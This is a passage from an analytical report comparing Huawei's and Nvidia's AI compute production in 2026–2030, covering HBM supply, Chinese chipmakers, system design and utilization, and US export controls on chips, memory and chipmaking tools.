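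**Nvidia's memory supply** affects the ratio just as much. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM falls to 44 percent, and that Rubin Ultra, its main chip in 2028, has 256 gigabytes. Early reports gave 1 terabyte, while newer ones mention configurations as small as 192 gigabytes because memory is so expensive. The same HBM would be enough for a third more chips at 192 gigabytes each, but only a quarter as many at 1 terabyte, though those chips would probably be faster. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM.

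### Smuggled memory

Smuggled HBM accounts for the 80,000 950DTs in the table and, indirectly, for about 150,000 of the 910Cs. Without those chips, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI infers the amount from the unusually high revenue of two distributors. But in September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the distributors' revenue had returned to normal. They believed this trade had stopped after SemiAnalysis exposed it, though they did not think all smuggling had ended. Either the trade resumed or some of the revenue that Epoch AI counts has another explanation.

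Epoch AI also tested an extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the $4,000 per stack that a Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026, it would cost more than $440 billion.

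### An optimistic 2030

Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. The assumed DRAM total is well above other estimates, some of which put China's capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month. Even under these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about a seventh of what Nvidia would have made in 2028.

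This rough calculation uses assumed specifications for the Ascend 980, because Huawei had not published any. Epoch AI assumed 384 gigabytes of memory and 16 petaFLOP/s at FP4. Huawei has since announced the same memory but 28 petaFLOP/s at FP4, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-re csúszik a Huawei Ascend 960 AI-chipje* (2026), which would make the scenario's FP4 output 75 percent higher. But H100-equivalents depend on FP8 speed, and Huawei's FP8 figure is 7.2 petaFLOP/s, below the 8 implied by Epoch AI's assumption. The new specifications therefore reduce the estimate in H100-equivalents by a tenth.

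### What changed in late 2026

Huawei announced its new roadmap after Epoch AI published the model, but the earlier launch of the 960DT adds little to total output. The 960DT has twice the FP8 speed of the 96-gigabyte 950DT but three times the memory, so it provides a third less compute per gigabyte of HBM. Unless Huawei gets the foreign memory it apparently plans to use, switching to the 960DT sooner could lower the total for 2027.

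The 960PR could matter more. It has 192 gigabytes of memory but only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, a combination similar to the 950PR's. If it also uses ordinary DRAM, the supply of HBM won't limit its production. Every million 960PRs would add about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as all the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 would support. Epoch AI considered this strategy but saw no sign of it in Huawei's plans for later chips. SMIC would still have to make the dies. If a 960PR needs four dies of the 950's size, a million of them would take roughly 8,500 wafers a month at the yields assumed earlier. That is manageable if SMIC can make 60,000 advanced wafers a month, but it is a large share of capacity if all of China can make fewer than 20,000.

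Shipments so far are consistent with Epoch AI's total for 2026. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of the year, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. That increase would be steep but similar to the one in 2025, when Huawei shipped a little over 300,000 of its roughly 800,000 chips in the first half. Demand should not be a problem, since Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

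The news about CXMT, by contrast, suggests a lower estimate for 2026. Its reported yields are close to the 25 percent used above, but the HBM3E wafers it started in November come too late for this year's chips. If CXMT's earlier small batches supported few or none of the 240,000 950DTs, Huawei's 2026 total would drop to as little as 760,000 H100-equivalents. That is still 3.3 percent of Nvidia's total, because Chinese HBM supplies so little of this year's compute. CXMT's progress will matter much more in 2027 and 2028.

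### Cambricon and the rest of China

Huawei is one of several Chinese companies that supply AI chips. IDC's figures imply that companies shipped about 2 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34 percent of the market and Huawei had 28 percent. Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent, or about 140,000 chips, followed by Cambricon with 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4 percent and Hygon with 3 percent.

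Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its better Siyuan 590 and 690 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. It is behind that plan, since its 5 percent share amounts to about 100,000 accelerators in half a year. According to McGuire, a Siyuan 590 has 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 from 2020, or about a quarter of an H100's. Even 500,000 chips of that speed would add only about 125,000 H100-equivalents.

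The four companies after Huawei together shipped about 380,000 chips. Another 19 percent of the market belongs to suppliers that TechNode doesn't list, some of which may be foreign. Chinese companies other than Huawei therefore shipped between 380,000 and 760,000 chips in six months, or 760,000 to 1.5 million a year at that rate. If these chips are on average as fast as a Siyuan 590, they add 190,000 to 380,000 H100-equivalents a year. If they are twice as fast, about what Moore Threads advertises for its S5000, they add 380,000 to 760,000.

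China's total for 2026 would then be between 1.1 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The lower end fits Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI compute. The lower end is also more likely because the smaller companies compete for the same scarce HBM and probably sell many weaker chips.

Market shares in units are a poor guide to compute. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 but did not specify which models, or whether they included the B200 and B300. Hardly any H200s had reached China by then, so most of the 678,000 must have been other models, and some may have been smuggled.

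### Google, Amazon and the American total

Nvidia doesn't account for all American AI compute either. McGuire estimated that Google would make around 3 million TPUs in 2025, with 34 percent as much total computing power as all of Nvidia's chips that year. If Cambricon had made 300,000 Siyuan 590s, by the same method they would have added 12 percent to Huawei's output in McGuire's high scenario.

If Google's output again equals 34 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, the two companies together will make about 31 million H100-equivalents. China's 1.1 to 1.6 million would be 3.5 to 5 percent of that, close to the 4 percent figure for Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Including Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators would lower China's percentage.

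## Is production or system design the limit?

Production limits how much AI compute China has in total. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's 2026 output would provide ten times as much useful compute as Huawei's even if Huawei's systems ran perfectly. System design matters most to a company that already has its chips and wants to train a large model on them. In a single cluster, a better network and better software could add as much useful compute as tens of thousands of extra chips.

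### What each side argues

Huawei presents system design as its way to compensate for weak chips, a strategy that takes poor manufacturing as given. In the 2025 speech that introduced the Atlas 950, Xu said that chipmaking in mainland China would stay behind for a relatively long time, so Huawei had to build on the process nodes it could get. It had decided to concentrate on "making breakthroughs by combining chips". Its research on the Unified Bus, the network that connects them, began in 2019.

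Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, emphasized the chip itself more. "We are closing the gap by innovating chip architectures," Guo told new employees in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. Guo compared Huawei to Apple, which did not lead in processors at first but succeeded by redesigning them and improving its software. The comparison leaves out Apple's access to the best foundry in the world to manufacture its designs, which Huawei lacks.

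Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan wrote that "system-level competitiveness matters more than ever". Chan thinks better racks, optical networks, software, multi-die chips and advanced packaging are narrowing the effective gap. The last two also depend on production, because a packaging plant has to assemble the chips without ruining too many.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis admire Huawei's engineering but expect the company to run short of parts. In their article on the CloudMatrix 384, they called Huawei's scale-up system "arguably a generation ahead" of what Nvidia and AMD were selling in April 2025, but they headed one section "China has No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". In their report on Ascend production that September, they wrote more bluntly, "Without Foreign HBM, China has no Domestic AI Accelerator Industry".

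McGuire argued in December 2025 that Huawei could not make up for weak chips by making more of them. By McGuire's estimate, even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. Supernodes would not change this, because Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 Atlas 950 SuperPoDs by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. A full SuperPoD is as fast as six or seven of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, but a CloudMatrix has less than half the 8-bit speed of one rack, so all of Huawei's systems together would match only about 6,000 Rubin racks.

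Epoch AI says Huawei is arguably most competitive in large systems, but that these are not a substitute for better chips. It also warns that such systems are hard to build. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip Blackwell rack, and a full SuperPoD has over a hundred times as many chips. Alibaba and Sugon, two of Huawei's Chinese competitors, have been more cautious and keep their fastest networks within a single rack.

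Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues instead that export restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, and defends licensed sales to China as a way to preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, but a protected market could plausibly help Huawei, because customers who have to use Ascend chips find the faults in its software and help to fix them.

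The behaviour of Chinese buyers supports both explanations. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Huawei has raised its chip prices and that buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest models. If system design were the main limit, Huawei should have trouble selling its chips. The article also cites Benjamin Ho of Maybank, who says SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity. Yet DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend chips only to run its AI models and still trains them largely on Nvidia chips. Buyers want more Ascends for running models, but for training they also want chips and software that work better.

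### Breaking down the gap

Epoch AI splits the difference between Nvidia's output and Huawei's into two factors:

**compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM**

Usable HBM is the memory that ends up in finished chips after manufacturing losses. Compute per gigabyte is the calculating speed a company gets from each gigabyte. The breakdown covers only Ascend chips with Chinese HBM.

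| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | Usable HBM | Per gigabyte | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2026 | 73 | 2.7 | about 200 |
| Compute, 2028 | 11 | 9 | about 100 |
| Memory bandwidth, 2026 | 73 | 0.96 | 71 |
| Memory bandwidth, 2028 | 11 | 2.9 | 32 |

Huawei's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, at 96 gigabytes each, hold 23 million gigabytes. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, at 288 gigabytes each, hold 1.7 billion gigabytes. That is about 74 times as much, close to the figure of 73.

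To match Nvidia in 2026, Huawei would need about six doublings of its supply of Chinese HBM, but less than one and a half doublings of its compute per gigabyte. By 2028 it would need just over three doublings of each. The limit therefore shifts from memory volume towards chip performance, although memory remains a slightly larger part of the gap.

Some of that shift comes from Huawei's own plans, because the Ascend 960 provides a third less compute per gigabyte of memory than the 96-gigabyte 950DT. If Huawei kept the 950DT's ratio in 2028, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte would be 6-fold instead of 9-fold, and the total gap would be about 66-fold. But Huawei would need 50 percent more logic silicon for the same memory, and Epoch AI points out that this could move the bottleneck to SMIC.

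Huawei's actual gap in 2026 is much smaller than 200-fold, because the company also has foreign HBM and a chip that probably doesn't need it.

| Chips counted, 2026 | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 121,000 | 190 |
| Foreign HBM added | 500,000 | 46 |
| 950PR added | 880,000 | 26 |

Foreign memory narrows the gap by a factor of about four, and the 950PR narrows it by a further factor of 1.8. These figures all measure peak speed, so they exclude the effect of system design.

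### How much better systems could add

Suppose Nvidia's systems run at 40 percent utilization, roughly what Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3.1. A Huawei system that never waited for data would run at 100 percent and do 2.5 times as much work as Nvidia's per unit of peak speed. No network or software could raise that ratio further. The table applies different levels of utilization to the 26-fold gap in peak output.

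| Huawei's utilization | Nvidia's utilization | Nvidia's lead in useful compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 35 |
| 40% | 40% | 26 |
| 52% | 40% | 20 |
| 100% | 40% | 10 |

Huawei has reported 30 percent utilization for its large mixture-of-experts model, Pangu Ultra MoE, and 52 percent for a simpler model, so a realistic range for the gap is about 20 to 35 times. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C does about a quarter less work than its specifications suggest. Applying that shortfall to all of Huawei's chips would raise the gap from 26 times to 34, which also fits the high end of the range.

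System design can still bring quick gains. Huawei's engineers got 1.6 times as much work from each chip by tuning the training of Pangu Ultra MoE. Huawei's chip output, measured in H100-equivalents, grew by about half between 2025 and 2026, if SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 is right. For that one model, better software therefore brought a slightly larger gain than a year's growth in production. But Huawei could repeat the improvement at most twice more before approaching 100 percent utilization, and each step gets harder.

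Software changes can make a badly tuned system more than 2.5 times as fast, because it starts well below 40 percent of what the hardware could do. In the SemiAnalysis test cited by Epoch AI, changing the serving program made an Nvidia rack almost five times as fast. Better algorithms can also reduce the calculation a task needs. But Nvidia's customers can use most of the same methods, especially when Chinese laboratories publish them.

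In decode, where memory bandwidth sets the limit, Nvidia's lead in total bandwidth is smaller, at 17 to 20 times. Huawei also has less room to improve how efficiently it uses bandwidth, because in its own test with DeepSeek-R1 it was only 6 to 13 percent behind the best Nvidia results per unit of bandwidth.

### One good cluster

A Chinese laboratory needs one cluster that can train a competitive model, not as much compute as Nvidia produces in total. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, at about 0.5 H100-equivalents each, would have the peak speed of about 80,000 H100s. That is 9 percent of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If the government gave one laboratory priority, it could supply several times as much.

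If such a cluster trained a model for 100 days at 30 percent utilization in FP8, it would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, around 11 times what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. DeepSeek would therefore have enough compute to train a very large model on these chips.

The largest American clusters are much bigger. In December 2025, McGuire put the largest data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so DeepSeek's cluster would have less than a third of the compute Colossus had a year ago. McGuire also notes that the compute for a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. If the largest cluster grew at that rate, it would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

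An estimate based on electricity gives a similar figure. American companies have planned several data centres of about a gigawatt each. If a fifth of the power went to cooling and other overheads, a gigawatt could run about 400,000 Blackwell chips at the power use of a GB200 NVL72, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. These figures are estimates of what a leading site could hold, not counts of installed chips. If they are roughly right, DeepSeek's cluster would have 7 to 8 percent of the compute of the largest American clusters, and matching one of those clusters would take more than Huawei's entire 2026 output.

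Xu's planned SuperCluster of 520,000 chips would do better. Xu said it would have 1.3 times the computing power of Colossus, though by McGuire's later count the two would be about equal. Production is again the obstacle, because the SuperCluster would need more 950DTs than Huawei will make in 2026.

When a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, the network and software largely determine what it can do with them. Raising utilization from 30 to 40 percent on 160,000 chips adds as much computing power as 53,000 more chips running at 30 percent. Those chips would cost about $2 billion at Huawei's September price, and DeepSeek could not buy them quickly even if it had the money.

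Handling failures may be the hardest part of system design. If Ascends failed as often as the chips in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a training job on 160,000 of them would stop about every 19 minutes. If the software saved the model every 10 minutes and took 3 minutes to restart, the cluster would lose more than a third of its time. About 35,000 Nvidia B300s would provide the same peak speed, and at the same failure rate a job on them would stop every 85 minutes and lose about 9 percent of its time. A laboratory with weak chips therefore needs software that can replace a failed part without stopping the whole job.

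One good cluster also isn't enough for a whole industry. The laboratory needs other chips to run experiments and serve its users, and other laboratories need clusters too. Kok and colleagues report that Ho expects fierce competition for domestic compute. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in their own data centres, but start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from these rivals.

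### Where the two limits meet

The smaller dies in Huawei's Ascend 950DT reduce the number of wafers needed but require a network that connects more chips. To reach 80,000 H100-equivalents, a company needs about 102,000 Ascend 910Cs or 160,000 950DTs, which is 57 percent more chips. At the yields estimated earlier, the dies for the 910Cs would take about 14,600 SMIC wafers, while those for the 950DTs would take 6,500, less than half as many. The smaller dies are worthwhile as long as the larger network doesn't cut utilization by more than half.

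System design raises production in the case of the 950PR. Huawei's systems can run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so Huawei can use 750,000 of these chips, which probably need no HBM. They provide 43 percent of Huawei's 2026 compute.

The mix of chips is also close to what serving needs. In their test with DeepSeek-R1, Zuo and colleagues used three 910Cs for prefill for every five for decode. Huawei's 950PRs in 2026 have the 8-bit speed of about 500,000 910Cs, and its chips with HBM have the memory bandwidth of about 830,000, which is the same ratio. Xu expects AI agents to lengthen prompts, which would create more work for the 950PR. Using more of the HBM chips for training would leave fewer for decode and upset the balance.

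Spare chips, by contrast, use up production to make a system more reliable. Huawei's UB-Mesh design has one spare for every 64 working chips, so a cluster of 160,000 would need 2,500 more. Its uneven network also reduces training speed by up to 7 percent, equivalent to losing about 11,000 of the cluster's chips. An American company can buy more chips to make up for such losses, but a Chinese company has to take them from another customer's order.

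### Controls on chips

If production is the limit, every foreign chip adds to what China can do. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. On Epoch AI's figures, that compute is 3.4 times Huawei's 2026 output. An equal split of the chips among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would let each company build a data centre almost three times as powerful as Colossus was in 2025. McGuire argues that Huawei's weakness "is evidence that the controls are working".

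Huang's argument is stronger if software and system design are the limit. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which export controls lead laboratories to use Ascends for more of their work, the laboratories find faults in the chips, and Huawei improves the software and the next chip. Selling Nvidia chips to China would weaken that cycle. But as long as Huawei sells every chip it can make, imported Nvidia chips mostly add to China's supply instead of replacing Ascends. They could still lower Huawei's prices and reduce the pressure on laboratories to adapt their models to Ascends.

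China's policy complicates both arguments. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. After Washington approved the H200, Beijing still held up large-scale imports for most of 2026 to protect its domestic industry, which is what Huang warns about. But if Beijing holds up imports anyway, offering more Nvidia chips might not preserve much American influence.

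Remote access may now matter more than direct sales. Hutong Research, cited in Kok and colleagues, estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this overseas compute to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase would be twice Huawei's 2026 output. BIS (2026) described its November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls.

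The rule is already having an effect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access could delay a future model and "sets everyone back in China". Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Analysts expect the rule to make Chinese companies more determined to use domestic chips, though Huawei can't supply many more in the near term.

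The effect of chip controls depends on how well they are enforced. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, that is more than 1 million H100s, at least as much compute as Huawei makes in a year. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China, because China counts goods by where they were made, even if they arrive through Malaysia or Indonesia. Some of these servers are unrestricted, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests that many contain AI chips. The Straits Times, by contrast, describes the smuggling of Nvidia's best chips as modest.

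### Controls on memory

The 73-fold gap in usable memory is the best argument for restricting HBM. Chips with foreign stacks provide about 43 percent of Huawei's compute in 2026, so controls matter even if some stacks get through. If Huawei could buy another 13 million stacks that worked in the 950DT, as many as China stockpiled in 2024, it could make about 2.6 million of those chips after packaging losses. They would provide 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 times Huawei's total 2026 output. The dies would take about 11,000 SMIC wafers a month, which is feasible if SMIC has the capacity that SemiAnalysis estimates.

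Patel and colleagues want controls to cover the equipment that CXMT needs to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. They think well-designed restrictions could slow the conversion considerably. Restricting CXMT alone would not be enough, because packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are developing some of the same steps and could do that work for CXMT.

The two main objections to controls on HBM are that Huawei can find partial substitutes, as it did for the 950PR, and that keeping Korean memory out of China guarantees CXMT a market for products that would otherwise struggle to compete. The benefit of the controls also shrinks as CXMT expands. If Epoch AI is right that the memory gap will fall from 73 to 11 by 2028, restricting imported HBM will delay Huawei much less at the end of the decade than it does now. Controls on the machines that make HBM could prolong the effect.

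### Controls on chipmaking tools

Controls on tools affect both parts of Epoch AI's breakdown. Better lithography would let SMIC make denser, faster chips, and CXMT needs imported machines to produce more memory. These controls matter more as chip performance accounts for more of the gap. They work slowly because factories can keep using the machines they already have.

The US and its allies have often imposed export controls on chipmaking equipment at different times. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands sometimes match new American rules six months later and sometimes never do. Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to adopt American controls, is meant to close this gap. Its sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, argues that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back the country's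 chip industry (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes selling China chipmaking equipment or powerful chips, EconoTimes reports.

European officials object to how the proposed controls would be imposed as well as to their cost. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through discussion rather than have one side impose them. 葉 reports that JPMorgan estimates the proposed controls could reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent. The bill could weaken the coalition it depends on if the dispute made the Netherlands less willing to cooperate on other controls.

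ASML argues that a ban would speed up China's development of chipmaking tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The EUV project in Shenzhen supports this to some extent, because China would have had less reason to start it if it could buy ASML's machines. But China has never been able to import an EUV machine and still had only a prototype at the end of 2025. Beijing already tells chipmakers to buy domestic equipment where they can. A wider ban would therefore add to an existing incentive, and the loss of machines and servicing would begin to hurt production much sooner than the added incentive would improve domestic tools.

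If system design were the main limit, there would be less for export controls to restrict. China makes optical modules in large quantities, and its companies can design networks and write software without American permission. The US could restrict the signal-processing chips in the fastest optical modules, or try harder to stop TSMC from unknowingly making Huawei's switch chips. Huawei could work around either measure with some loss of speed or energy efficiency.
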